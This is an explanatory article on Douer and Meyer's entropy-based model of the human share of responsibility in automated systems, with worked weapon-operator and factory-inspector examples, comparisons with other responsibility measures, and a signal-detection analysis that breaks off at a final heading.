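# Why assigning functions to a human does not settle the human's share of responsibility for a system's outcomes

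## Human roles in automated systems and the kinds of responsibility

Automated systems divide work between people and machines, which engineers call *function allocation*. In a hospital, an airliner or an air-defence battery, software may gather information, evaluate it, recommend an action or carry the action out, and a person does the remaining tasks. The machine part is the *automated module*, and the word *system* covers the human and the module together. Whoever makes the final decision may have to answer for the result, but that person often has little influence on it.

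Suppose a weapon detects objects, classifies each one as a target or a non-target, and fires only after an operator approves. The operator sees only the classification on a screen, with no camera feed or radar picture, and approves every object labeled a target. Formally, the operator decides whether to use force. But if an engineer replaced the operator with a relay that closes whenever the label "target" appears, the weapon would fire at exactly the same objects. Although the operator could have refused any single shot, someone who has only the label to go on has no grounds for refusing one shot rather than another.

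Douer and Meyer (2018) argued in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* that humans often have a small share in determining an automated system's outcomes, even when they hold major functions in it. *IEEE Transactions on Automation Science and Engineering* published the final version of the paper in 2020. The claim rests on two older bodies of work, one about how people and machines divide tasks and the other about what "responsible" means.

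### The four functions

The standard way to describe the split comes from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, who wanted an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. Their model has four functions in sequence. A system acquires information, analyses it to work out what state the world is in, selects an action, and carries the action out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic, so one system may have automatic sensing and manual firing, or the reverse. For a weapon the possibilities look roughly like this:

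| Function | Manual | Shared | Automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | A lookout watches the sky | The operator watches a camera while the module reads the radar | Sensors alone collect the data |
| Analysing information | The operator judges what the object is | The operator weighs the module's classification against a judgement of his or her own | The module classifies the object |
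| Selecting an action | The operator decides whether to fire | The module recommends and the operator decides | The module decides |
| Carrying out the action | The operator aims and fires | The module aims and the operator fires | The module locks on and fires |

Many systems, such as industrial control-room alarms and malware detection software, automate the analysis and leave the choice of action to a person. The division of functions between human and system can also change from moment to moment. A car with automatic emergency braking leaves the brakes to the driver until it detects an emergency developing too fast for human reflexes, and then overrides the driver.

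In the opening case, the module has the first two functions and the last, and the operator has the third. The operator's decision depends on the analysis, which depends on the data. Since the module supplies both, the operator can base the decision only on the module's output. Douer and Meyer ask whether, in this arrangement, a person who receives all the information about an event through the machine and acts as it indicates should be responsible for the harm that follows.

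### In the loop and on the loop

Policy documents usually describe the human as *in the loop*, where the system acts only if a human approves, or *on the loop*, where it acts unless a human stops it. Douer and Meyer modelled both arrangements for a weapon whose operator can also order an attack on something that its classification module has labelled a non-target. If one ignores the time available for a decision, the two arrangements pass the same information through the same channels, and Douer and Meyer found that they can give the human the same share in the outcome.

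Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, draw a sharper distinction based on causal structure. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce any output without that person's contribution, and on the loop if the process produces outputs by default and the person can prevent or change them. Baum and Laux point out that the scale of automation levels used by Parasuraman and his co-authors crosses from one to the other without marking the change. At level 5, the computer carries out a suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. The scale treats this as one more step of machine authority, even though the computer can now act without the human's contribution.

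One person can hold both positions. Baum and Laux describe a car that asks its driver to confirm each lane change but picks its own route around traffic unless the driver objects. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routing. When the car brakes in an emergency, the driver is in neither position in any useful sense, because the braking is over before a person could correct it.

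An operator who must sign off on every output, and always does, is in the loop by Baum and Laux's definition, which counts a compulsory sign-off "however routine" it is. By Douer and Meyer's measure, the same operator's share of responsibility is zero, because the module's classification completely determines what the system does. The two verdicts are compatible because Baum and Laux ask whether the process could have produced an output without the human, while Douer and Meyer ask how much of the difference between one output and another comes from the human. If an operator approves every target a weapon system proposes, the approval is necessary for each shot but has no effect on which objects the weapon shoots at.

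Baum and Laux do not treat a person's position as enough to settle their responsibility. Two people in the same position may differ in whether they form a judgement independently or only through the machine. A radiologist who examines the mammogram and considers the patient's history, as well as reading what the software has flagged, contributes her own judgement to the decision. The distinction also matters in law. Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation concerns decisions "based solely on automated processing", and lawyers widely read it as requiring a person in the loop. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight, which on Baum and Laux's account means an on-the-loop position and a real capacity to intervene, and a person can have the position without the capacity.

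### Four kinds of responsibility

The word "responsible" is ambiguous, which makes it harder to see the difference between having a function and being responsible for an outcome. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated the ambiguity with a story about a drunken sea captain. *Hart on Responsibility* reproduces part of it. As captain, the man was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew, meaning that he had a duty to protect them. He got drunk every night of his last voyage and was responsible for the loss of the ship, meaning that he caused it. Hart distinguished four senses of responsibility: role, causal, liability and capacity. Capacity responsibility means having the mental capacities a person needs to be fairly held to account. Later writers often assume capacity and split liability into legal and moral kinds, so the four kinds that matter here are role, causal, legal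 and moral responsibility.

*Responsibility* (Tognazzini, 2013) gives everyday examples of four kinds of responsibility. A new father has a *role responsibility* to help care for his child because he is a parent. A guest who knocks a vase off a table bears *causal responsibility* for the breakage, just as a weather pattern may be responsible for a humid summer. If the guest did it on purpose, a court may hold him *legally responsible* and order him to pay. The host and the other guests may also resent and rebuke him, and in doing so they judge him *morally responsible*. A guest who broke the vase by stumbling may well be neither legally nor morally responsible, though he is still causally responsible.

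*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) sets out conditions for each kind of responsibility. To be morally responsible for an event, a person must have been a cause of it, must have been able in practice to do otherwise, and must have been in a position to foresee the consequences. To be blameworthy, the person must also have fallen short of a moral duty or of a standard of care that others can expect. Negligence, the main basis for claims of wrongful harm in common-law countries, has four elements: the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care, the defendant breached it, the breach caused the harm, and the harm fell within the scope of the duty. Causation is therefore necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility, blame or negligence. Holding a duty is not sufficient either, so establishing who had the job does not settle who is liable.

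The philosopher Nicole Vincent, building on Hart, distinguishes six concepts of responsibility and maps the links between them in *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts*. One of them, *outcome responsibility*, is the sense in which an investigator asks who is responsible for a disaster. It depends on both causal responsibility and role responsibility. According to a summary in Philosophical Disquisitions (2011), this is because almost any outcome has many causes, and the duties attached to a role provide a reason to single out one of them.

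An election in Kentucky shows how much a person's role can differ from their effect on the outcome. In *A Difference-Making Framework for Intuitive Judgments of Responsibility*, Lagnado and Gerstenberg retell the story of Robert McDonald, who tied for a city council seat with 669 votes. His wife had woken shortly before the polls closed and asked whether she should run up and vote, and he told her not to bother. Nobody had expected one vote to matter, so her role seemed minimal beforehand, but her staying home made the difference between a win and a tie. The weapon operator is in the opposite position, with an important role but no effect on which objects the weapon attacks.

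### Causes, shares and comparative responsibility

The term "causal responsibility" is also ambiguous. For Porter and colleagues, a person either is or is not a cause of an event, regardless of whether they were the main cause. A person counts as a cause if their conduct was a necessary element of some set of conditions that together sufficed for the event. The operator who approves everything meets this test, because the label and the approval together suffice for the shot, and the label alone does not. Douer and Meyer instead treat causal responsibility as a quantity. Their *human share* runs from 0 to 1 and measures the part of the variation in the system's actions that the machine's variables leave unexplained. An operator can therefore be a cause of a shot and still have a human share of zero, and many arguments about human control go wrong by confusing the two senses.

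Douer and Meyer relate the idea of a share to the legal concept of *comparative responsibility*, which divides fault among several parties. The concept comes from tort law, the part of private law that compensates people for wrongful harm. If a court finds a driver 70 per cent at fault for a collision and the injured pedestrian 30 per cent, the pedestrian recovers 70 per cent of the loss under the simplest version of the doctrine. Douer and Meyer also assign each party a share, but of causal contribution rather than fault.

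A causal share of responsibility differs from a share of fault apportioned by a court in two ways. It can be assigned without finding that anyone did something wrong, and part of it can go to a machine. Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system can have tasks but no legal or moral duties, since it is neither a legal person nor a moral agent. A human causal share of 0.1 therefore does not mean that the machine bears nine tenths of the blame. Someone else, such as a manufacturer or a commander, may bear it, or there may be a *responsibility gap*, where no one can fairly be held responsible for the harm or nobody can divide the responsibility.

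### The claim

Function allocation determines a person's role responsibility, meaning the duties they have and must answer for. Their causal responsibility depends on the allocation but also on skill, information, authority and chance, so the allocation alone cannot determine it.

Skill matters relative to the machine's, because an operator who is much worse than the module at telling targets from non-targets will sensibly defer to it, and the module's classifications will then determine the outcomes. Information matters because even a very able operator cannot improve on a classification without some evidence that it does not already reflect. The operator may also lack authority. Douer and Meyer cite what earlier researchers called a responsibility-authority double bind, in which an organisation gives a person a task but withholds the power to control the process involved. The chance to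 affect outcomes matters too, because an operator with full power to override the module may still alter them very little if an override would rarely change anything.

Douer and Meyer claim only that the human share is often low. In their model, a person with good independent information and a weak machine can determine nearly all of the outcome. Their figure is an average, calculated in advance, over the many cases a system will handle, so it does not measure what one operator contributed to one accident.

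Most importantly, this claim is about causal shares and does not by itself excuse anyone. Douer and Meyer warn that a system may expose its operator to unjustified liability, making the operator a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a failure that he or she had little power to prevent. But inferring an excuse from a low share requires further premises about what the person could have known and done. A second weapon operator might have a camera and orders to check each object against it, but never look. Like the operator with only a screen of labels, this one approves whatever the module flags, so the human share is zero in both cases, even though only the second operator could have done the job.

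## Measuring the human share of an outcome

The human share of zero for both weapon operators comes from a calculation. Douer and Meyer model a system as a network of variables that pass information to one another. They then ask how uncertain an observer would still be about the system's actions after seeing all the variables on the machine's side. They measure that uncertainty with *entropy*, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948 for the study of communication.

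### Entropy and conditional entropy

Entropy starts from the idea that a rare event is more surprising than a common one. An event with probability p has a surprise of −log₂ p, measured in *bits*. Heads on a fair coin has a probability of one half and a surprise of 1 bit, an event with a probability of one quarter has 2 bits, and a certain event has none. The entropy of a variable is its average surprise, with each possible value weighted by its probability:

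$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 p(x)$$

If a module labels 20 per cent of objects "target" and the rest "non-target", the label "target" has a surprise of 2.32 bits and "non-target" a surprise of 0.32 bits. The entropy of the label is the average surprise, 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.8 × 0.32, or about 0.72 bits. A fair coin has more entropy because it is harder to predict. Any guess about the coin has a 50 per cent chance of being right, while always guessing "non-target" would be right 80 per cent of the time. A module that gave every object the same label would have an entropy of zero.

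*Conditional entropy*, written H(X|Y), is the uncertainty left in X once Y is known. It is the average of X's entropy at each value of Y, weighted by how often that value occurs. H(X|Y) is zero if Y fully determines X and equals H(X) if Y has no bearing on X. The difference between H(X) and H(X|Y) is the *mutual information* of the two variables. It is symmetrical, so knowing Y reduces the uncertainty about X by exactly as much as knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y.

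### The definition, with an example

Let Z be the action that the system carries out. On the machine's side are the readings it acquires (Y₁ to Yₘ), the result of its analysis (Yₐ) and the action it selects (Yₛ). Douer and Meyer define the human share as

$$\text{human share} = \frac{H(Z \mid Y_1,\dots,Y_m,\,Y_a,\,Y_s)}{H(Z)}$$

The human's share is a ratio of two uncertainties. The denominator is how uncertain the action is to someone who knows only how often the system acts. The numerator is how uncertain it remains to someone who also knows all of the machine's variables. Douer and Meyer assume that nothing inside the system loses or garbles information, so any remaining uncertainty must come from the human.

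The formula becomes much simpler for a *binary aid*, which sorts cases into two classes and leaves the decision to a person. Y is now just the label and X is the person's choice. Because the choice determines the action, X can stand in for Z:

$$\text{human share} = \frac{H(X \mid Y)}{H(X)} = \frac{H(X,Y) - H(Y)}{H(X)}$$

H(X,Y) is the joint entropy, the uncertainty about the label and the choice taken as a pair. Suppose that the module flags 20 per cent of objects as targets, and that the operator engages 95 per cent of the flagged objects and 1 per cent of the others. Out of 1,000 objects:

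| | Operator engages | Operator refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 792 | 800 |
| Total | 198 | 802 | 1,000 |

The operator engages 19.8 per cent of all objects, so the entropy of the operator's choices, H(X), is about 0.718 bits. The operator engages 95 per cent of flagged objects, which gives an entropy of 0.286 bits, and 1 per cent of the others, which gives 0.081 bits. Flagged objects make up 20 per cent of the total, so the weighted average is 0.2 × 0.286 + 0.8 × 0.081, or about 0.122 bits. Dividing 0.122 by 0.718 gives a human share of about 17 per cent, although the operator decides all 1,000 cases and can overrule any label.

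The operator departs from the module in only 18 cases out of 1,000, or 1.8 per cent, but has a 17 per cent share because the measure counts in bits, which gives rare departures more weight. An operator who engaged 80 per cent of the flagged objects and 5 per cent of the others would depart from the module in 80 cases out of 1,000 and have a share of about 52 per cent. The share is therefore more useful for ranking designs than as a number to interpret on its own. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021), a survey of formal responsibility measures, similarly notes that a particular value of such a measure may mean little, but that the values can still rank events by causal relevance.

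Readers who check these figures against the later papers will find a misprint. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) and *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) both print the numerator as H(X,Y) − H(X), which is the uncertainty about the machine's label once the human's choice is known. It should be the uncertainty about the human's choice once the machine's label is known, and both papers give the correct ratio, H(X|Y)/H(X), just before the error. The misprint is easy to miss because in the example it gives 17.5 per cent instead of 17.0. But if a module flagged half of all objects and an operator ignored it and engaged 1 per cent at random, the misprinted formula would give a share of more than 12, when the maximum is 1.

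### What zero and one mean

A share of zero means that the machine's variables completely determine the action. Douer and colleagues found a share of zero in the control room of an Israeli cheese factory. When a sensor reports that a milk tank is empty, the operator presses a button that flushes the tank with detergent. About once a month, one of the 30 sensors fails and reports a full tank as empty. Each tank produces 4.8 true alerts a day, so 99.975 per cent of alerts are correct.

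The operators have some information of their own, because they remember roughly when they last filled each tank. They estimated that they could judge a tank's state correctly nine times in ten. But even when an operator thinks a tank is full, the probability that it is empty is still 99.775 per cent after an alert. Flushing a full tank costs 5,040 shekels on average, and walking over to check an empty one costs about 750 in lost production. For an operator who suspects a false alert, the expected cost of checking is therefore about 748 shekels and the expected cost of obeying is about 11. An operator who minimises these costs will obey every alert, whatever they remember about the tank, so the human share is zero.

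At the other end, a share of one means that the action is statistically independent of everything on the machine's side. Douer and Meyer then regard the human as fully responsible, in the causal sense, for the system's output. They relate their measure to Theil's uncertainty coefficient, an older statistic for the proportion of uncertainty about one variable that knowing another removes. For a binary aid, the human share is one minus that coefficient. In the example, the label removes 83 per cent of the uncertainty about the operator's choice, so the human share is 17 per cent. A real operator's share depends largely on detection sensitivity, which is how well the human and the module can each tell targets from non-targets.

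### Where the share can mislead

The odd results below follow from the formula by arithmetic alone, not from experiments. Douer and Meyer's reply to most of them is the scope they claim for the model.

If an operator ignores the screen and flips a coin for every object, the label has no bearing on the choice, so H(X|Y) equals H(X) and the human share is 1. If an operator and a module both recognise every target, the label leaves no uncertainty about the operator's choice, so the human share is 0, even though the operator could have done the whole job alone. The human share therefore does not show how skilled or careful the operator is.

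Douer and Meyer can answer that they set out to measure the human's *unique* contribution, and a perfect operator adds nothing to what a perfect module already supplies. Their predictions for weapons also assume a rational operator who knows how accurate the module is and chooses whatever has the best expected payoff. Such an operator would not flip coins when better evidence was available. The objection therefore doesn't apply to those predictions, but it still applies to a share calculated from the logs of a real control room, where the staff may be tired or guessing.

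If an analyst can find out afterwards what each object really was, the two kinds of unpredictability come apart. Call the object's true kind T. Then

$$H(X \mid Y) = I(X;T \mid Y) + H(X \mid Y,T)$$

where I(X;T|Y) is the mutual information between the choice and the truth once the label is known. This term is large when the operator notices real differences that the label misses. The last term is the unpredictability that remains even when both the label and the truth are known, and for the coin-flipper it accounts for the entire share. Someone who reported the two terms separately would not mistake caprice for judgement.

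#### Who gets the shared information

In the running example, 0.596 of the 0.718 bits of uncertainty about the action are mutual information between the label and the choice. The formula assigns all of this shared information to the machine, because it takes the machine's variables as known and counts only the remaining uncertainty as the human's share. One could equally well take the human's choice as known. Since the choice determines the action, no uncertainty would remain, and the machine's unique share would be 0. This holds for every binary aid that leaves the final choice to a person, however closely that person follows the aid.

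In *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) measure the human share of a text written with the help of a language model. They calculate how surprising the finished text is, then what fraction of that surprise disappears once the human's input is known. To test the measure, they gave language models inputs with less and less human content: a full draft to polish, a summary, a title or only a subject. The scores fell in that order for paper abstracts, news articles, patent abstracts and poems. Human annotators also judged which text had more human input in each of 1,500 pairs, and their judgements matched the scores in 95.93 per cent of them, although the test included only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1.

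The ratio suits a writer, who acts first and leaves the machine to fill in the rest. An operator who approves or refuses acts last, so the same ratio would give that operator a score of 1 every time, even for approving whatever the module flags. Douer and Meyer therefore have a good reason to start from the machine if they want to know whether a decision-maker adds anything. The drawback is that the 83 per cent in the example is the part of the action that the label predicts. Some of it may be information that the operator also had independently, so it does not measure the module's unique contribution.

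#### Rare vetoes and harm

Suppose an operator follows the module except for one flagged object in a thousand, which is always a bus full of civilians that the operator refuses to fire at. If the module flags 20 per cent of objects, the human share is about 0.3 per cent. The share would be the same if the buses were empty, or if the operator refused one flagged object in a thousand at random, because entropy depends on how often things happen and not on how much they matter.

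For the same reason, the share concerns the action and not the harm. It is 17 per cent whether the 18 departures in the running example all corrected the module's mistakes or were all mistakes by the operator. Douer and Meyer's calculations for weapons use costs and benefits only to predict what a rational operator would choose. Once the frequencies of the choices are fixed, costs and benefits no longer affect the share.

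Douer and Meyer intend the share, an average over many cases, as an additional tool for comparing designs and policies. For single past events, they propose separate measures in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023). This is a fair reply to someone who wants to use the share after an accident. It is less convincing for a designer who keeps a human in a system to catch rare disasters, because the average leaves out the benefit the designer wants from the human. Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, also distinguish forward-looking from backward-looking responsibility, but they define the forward-looking kind over all possible plays of a game. Such a definition might better suit a human whose veto is rarely needed.

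#### Association and intervention

Douer and Meyer say that a share of zero means the same outcomes would have occurred without the human. The formula alone cannot establish this, because it uses only the observed pattern of labels and choices. Two operators could both make choices that always match the labels of a perfect module, one by copying the label from a screen and the other, who has no screen, by looking at each object directly and never making a mistake. Both have a share of zero, although the module has no influence on the second operator. An experimenter could tell them apart by feeding random labels to the screen, since only the first operator's choices would change.

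Noise in the equipment, by contrast, can inflate the measured human share. Suppose an operator approves every flagged object and nothing else, and the launcher jams at random 5 per cent of the time. An analyst who knows only the labels and calculates the share from what was fired will find a human share of about 8 per cent, even though the operator contributes nothing. Douer and Meyer assume there is no internal noise, which rules this case out in theory, but in practice the analyst has to record the jams and count them among the machine's variables.

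#### Which cases count

Entropy calculations of this kind assume that the system is *stationary*, meaning that its probabilities stay the same over time, and *ergodic*, meaning that one long record is enough to reveal them. Suppose an operator follows a module's labels for a month, and then a technician crosses two wires, which reverses every label. For another month, the operator, who knows about the fault, does the opposite of what each label indicates and handles the same number of objects. In each month the label completely determines the choice, so the share is 0. In the pooled data, however, the operator engaged 20 per cent of objects under either label, so the label appears to have no bearing on the choice and the share rises to 1.

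The second month also shows that the human's share can be zero even when the human's absence would make a large difference. A relay in the operator's place would have fired at every object that the module had classified as harmless.

Douer and Meyer state the requirement and suggest ways to handle it. Analysts can restrict the calculation to stable periods, repeat it until the figure settles, or vary the inputs to see how much the share changes. In their laboratory work, they used only data collected after the participants had stopped learning. Where none of this is possible, they advise treating the figures with caution.

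An incomplete log can give the wrong share even if the system is stationary. Many approval systems might record only the cases that the machine put forward. If the log in the running example contained only the 200 flagged objects, Y would never vary, so knowing it would remove no uncertainty about X, and the human share would be 100 per cent instead of 17. If the operator had also approved all 200, H(X), the denominator, would be zero and the share would be undefined. Douer and Meyer avoid the problem by including every object that the weapon detects, flagged or not.

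### Other ways of dividing the contribution

One alternative still uses entropy but does not assign the shared information to either side. *Partial information decomposition* divides the information that two sources give about a result into four parts: what only the first gives, what only the second gives, what both give separately, and what they give only in combination. Researchers disagree about how to calculate these parts in general. The disagreement does not matter for a binary aid, because once the choice is known, the label adds no information about the action, so the machine-only part and the combination part must both be zero. In the running example, 17 per cent belongs to the human alone and the other 83 per cent is shared. The human figure is unchanged, but readers could no longer attribute the rest to the machine.

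The *Shapley value*, from cooperative game theory, divides the shared part. If contributors join a project one at a time, a contributor's Shapley value is the average amount they add on arrival, taken over all possible orders. Douer and Meyer's share corresponds to the one order in which the machine arrives first and the human last. With the label and the choice as the two contributors, the human adds 0.122 bits when arriving last and 0.718 bits when arriving first. The average is 0.420 bits, or 58 per cent of the total.

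This calculation overstates the operator's share, because the operator's choice already includes whatever they took from the label. Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2020) address this in *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* by crediting each part of a system only with what it adds to what it received. In their example, a late train delays a second train, which in turn delays a third. The second train's *intrinsic contribution* to the final delay is only the delay it added itself. They write the result as a function of independent noise terms, one for each part of the system, and calculate the Shapley values of those terms. They also interpret the procedure in terms of interventions, because they think conditioning on ordinary observations has no direct causal meaning.

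Applying this to the weapon requires a model of how the operator decides. Suppose the operator follows the label 94 per cent of the time, engages regardless of it 1 per cent of the time and refuses regardless of it 5 per cent of the time. This model reproduces the table above. Knowing which of these three modes the operator is in, without knowing the label, removes 0.039 bits of uncertainty about the action. If the label is already known, knowing the mode removes the remaining 0.122 bits. The average is 0.081 bits, so the human's share is 11 per cent. A Shapley value can therefore put the human share well above or well below 17 per cent, depending on what one counts as a contributor.

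| Method | Operator in the example | Coin-flipper | Perfect operator, perfect module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douer and Meyer's share | 17% | 100% | 0% |
| Starting from the human's choice | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Partial information decomposition | 17% human alone, 83% shared | 100% human alone | 100% shared |
| Shapley value of label and choice | 58% | 100% | 50% |
| Shapley value of noise terms | 11% | 100% | 0% |

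In the bottom right-hand cell, the module's share is also zero. If the operator and the module both simply register what each object is, all the variation in the action comes from the objects. An analyst can see this only by including the objects in the causal model. Janzing and colleagues warn that leaving out an earlier cause makes a later one look as if it had contributed what it merely passed on. The calculation of 11 per cent leaves the objects out, so the other 89 per cent is the combined share of the module and the objects. The coin-flipper's share is 100 per cent by every method, because none of the methods measures whether the actions were right.

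Janzing and colleagues also explain why no single measure suits every purpose. Three authors write a document in turn, each adding one section, but the last could have altered all three. If the first section contains an error, the last author may blame the first for writing it and the second for not correcting it. An operator who approves a machine's proposals is in a position like the last author's, contributing little but having a great deal of power to change the result.

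Janzing and colleagues measure contribution, and they defend this choice with the example of a driver who transports a bank's money. The driver could steal the cash, so in one sense has a large influence on the bank's revenue, but nobody would list the driver among the factors behind that revenue unless thefts were reasonably common. Measuring contribution makes sense for explaining revenue, but a safety engineer would be more interested in what the person could do, and would want to know about the operator's rare veto for the same reason that a bank vets its drivers.

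In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) directly measure the harm from systems in which an AI model decides the cases it is confident about and passes the others to a person. They subtract the probability of a wrong decision if the person handled every case alone from the probability under the combined system, and count any negative result as zero. If the person alone would be wrong in 4 per cent of cases and the combined system is wrong in 6 per cent, the result is 0.02. They then reduce this figure to allow for the system's savings.

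This would answer two of the objections to Douer and Meyer's share, since it concerns bad outcomes and compares two arrangements that someone could put in place. But the number applies to the decision to deploy the system and does not measure how much the person in the system contributes. It is zero for any system that makes fewer mistakes than the person alone, whether the person does most of the work or none. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin also criticise Shapley-based methods for assigning more blame to whoever contributes more to a task. The same criticism would apply to Douer and Meyer's share if someone used it to measure blame, but it is a causal share, not a measure of blame.

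The most direct published criticism of Douer and Meyer's measure comes from research on traffic. In *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility*, George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023) include it among measures that suit fairly abstract situations, in which an agent can choose not to act. A car on a road has no such option, because standing still also affects everyone nearby. This criticism applies less to Douer and Meyer's measure than to some of the others, because entropy needs no special "no action" case and their weapon model already treats staying passive as one of the operator's choices. However, their measure does not capture how one road user limits what another can do.

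George and colleagues measure that limitation by counting moves. They compare the number of collision-free moves open to the affected agent with the number it would have had if the other agent had made a prescribed default move:

$$\text{reduction} = \frac{n_{\text{default}} - n_{\text{actual}}}{n_{\text{default}}}$$

In one example from George and colleagues, two agents share a single lane on a grid, and the default is to stay put. If the left-hand agent stays put, the other has six feasible moves. If it moves one step towards the other, five remain, a reduction of 1/6, or 0.17. If it backs away, the other has seven moves and the result is −0.17, which the researchers call courteous. A value of 1 means that the agent has left the other with no safe move, and the researchers would then hold it completely responsible for the other's state.

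Such a count, applied to a person and an automated module, would show when the person has no safe option left, which entropy misses. For example, a driver who takes over from an automated car half a second before a crash may have no safe manoeuvre left, whatever the usual relation between the car's behaviour and the driver's. The method covers a single instant, so it does not give an average human share. It also assumes that the agents act simultaneously with perfect information, and it treats all feasible moves alike. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) extends it from grid squares to continuous movement, and *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (2026) extends it to groups of agents.

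The result also depends on which move is the default. If the default in the lane is to keep moving one step to the right, the step that scored 0.17 scores 0 instead, because an agent that makes its default move bears no responsibility by definition. George and colleagues intend this, since they want traffic norms to affect the result. But before anyone can calculate responsibility this way, someone has to decide what a driver or a machine ought to have done. Douer and Meyer's share can be calculated from the frequencies alone.

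## How relative skill and shared aims set the human share

A designer can get those frequencies from a log once the system is running, but must predict them to know the human share before it is built. Douer and Meyer predict them with *signal detection theory*, which describes how a person or a machine should choose between two answers when the evidence is imperfect.

### Sensitivity and the response criterion

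Douer and Meyer apply the theory to a factory inspector who sees one item at a time and, judging only by its length, either accepts it or discards it as defective. Defective items are longer on average, but the lengths of good and defective items follow overlapping bell curves, so some good items are longer than some defective ones.

*Detection sensitivity*, written d', is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. At a d' of 0 the curves coincide and the length is no help, while at 3 they hardly overlap. Sensitivity depends on the evidence as well as the person, so either a better gauge or a sharper eye could raise it.

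The inspector also needs a cutoff, a length above which to discard. A lower cutoff catches more defects but wastes more good items. The best position depends on how common defects are and on what each mistake costs. Signal detection theory expresses this as a *response criterion*, β, which is how many times likelier a reading must be for a defective item than for a good one before the detector should answer "defect". If p is the proportion of defective items and V the value of each result, the criterion with the best expected payoff is

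$$\beta = \frac{1-p}{p}\times\frac{V_{\text{good accepted}}-V_{\text{good discarded}}}{V_{\text{defect discarded}}-V_{\text{defect accepted}}}$$

In the example, 40 per cent of items are defective. The inspector gains 1 point for every correct decision, loses 1 for discarding a good item and loses 2 for accepting a defective one. The criterion is therefore 0.6/0.4 × 2/3 = 1. Good items are more common, which favours accepting, but accepting a defective item loses more points than discarding a good one, and the two effects cancel out.

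If the two curves are bell curves of equal width and the zero of the scale is midway between them, a reading of x is e^(d'x) times as likely for a defective item as for a good one. The criterion β therefore corresponds to a cutoff of ln β divided by d', which is 0 when β is 1. With this cutoff, an inspector with a d' of 1, working alone, catches 69 per cent of the defects and wrongly discards 31 per cent of the good items.

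### How a second opinion moves the cutoff

Now the factory adds a module that measures another property of each item and shows a red light if the item looks defective and a green light if not. Suppose the module is as good as the inspector, with a d' of 1 and a criterion of 1. It shows red for 69 per cent of defective items and 31 per cent of good ones, so a red light is about 2.24 times as likely for a defective item as for a good one.

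By Bayes' rule, a red light multiplies the odds of a defect by 2.24, which raises the probability from 40 to 60 per cent. A green light divides the odds by the same number, which lowers the probability to 23 per cent. A rational inspector puts the new probability into the formula and gets a criterion of 0.45 after red and 2.24 after green. On the length scale, the cutoffs are −0.8 and +0.8, which are 1.6 apart. The inspector still looks at every item, but needs less evidence to discard one that the module has flagged.

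The distance between the cutoffs shows how much weight the inspector gives to the module. Meyer and Kuchar (2020) explain in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* that the best ratio between the two criteria depends only on how well the light separates the two kinds of item, not on the payoffs or the inspector's own ability. The inspector then divides the logarithm of each criterion by his or her own d' to get the cutoff, so a more able inspector's cutoffs are closer together.

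### One inspector, two modules

Suppose the factory replaces the module with one that has a d' of 2.3 and changes nothing else. A red light is then seven times as likely for a defective item as for a good one.

| | Module with d' = 1 | Module with d' = 2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Defective items that get a red light | 69% | 87% |
| Good items that get a red light | 31% | 13% |
| Chance of a defect after red | 60% | 82% |
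| Chance of a defect after green | 23% | 9% |
| Distance between the inspector's cutoffs | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| Red-light items accepted, per 1,000 items | 97 | 8 |
| Green-light items discarded, per 1,000 items | 86 | 8 |
| Uncertainty about the decision, in bits | 0.993 | 0.983 |
| Uncertainty left once the light is known, in bits | 0.684 | 0.116 |
| Human share | 69% | 12% |

The inspector has the same duties, the same authority to overrule the light and the same ability to judge length as before, but the inspector's share has dropped from 69 per cent to 12 per cent. The inspector now accepts a red-light item only if the reading is below −1.9. Only about 7 per cent of good items and fewer than 1 per cent of defective ones are that short.

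The better module would catch 87.5 per cent of the defects alone. When the inspector has the final word, the system catches about 87.8 per cent, and the proportion of good items it accepts rises by the same amount. In 1,000 items, the inspector overrules the better module about 16 times and is right a little over nine times, for a net gain of three correct decisions. The inspector overrules the weaker module 183 times and raises the proportion of correct decisions from 69 per cent to 74. The inspector adds about 7 points per 1,000 items to the better module's score and about 122 to the weaker module's.

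This is typical of pairs of unequal detectors. Meyer and Kuchar calculated the best sensitivity that a person and a two-way light can reach together. A person with a d' of 1 reaches about 1.08 with an aid of 0.5, 1.3 with an aid of 1, and 2.06 with an aid of 2. The pair gains most over its better member when the two are about equally good. Their rule of thumb for the combined sensitivity is

$$d'_{\text{combined}} \approx \sqrt{d'^{2}_{H} + d'^{2}_{A} - 0.3\,d'_{H}\,d'_{A}}$$

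where H stands for the human and A for the aid. Douer and Meyer reprint this formula with both sensitivities in the last term squared, which must be a slip. For two detectors with a d' of 2.3, their version gives a combined sensitivity of about 1.5, worse than either alone.

### The two propositions

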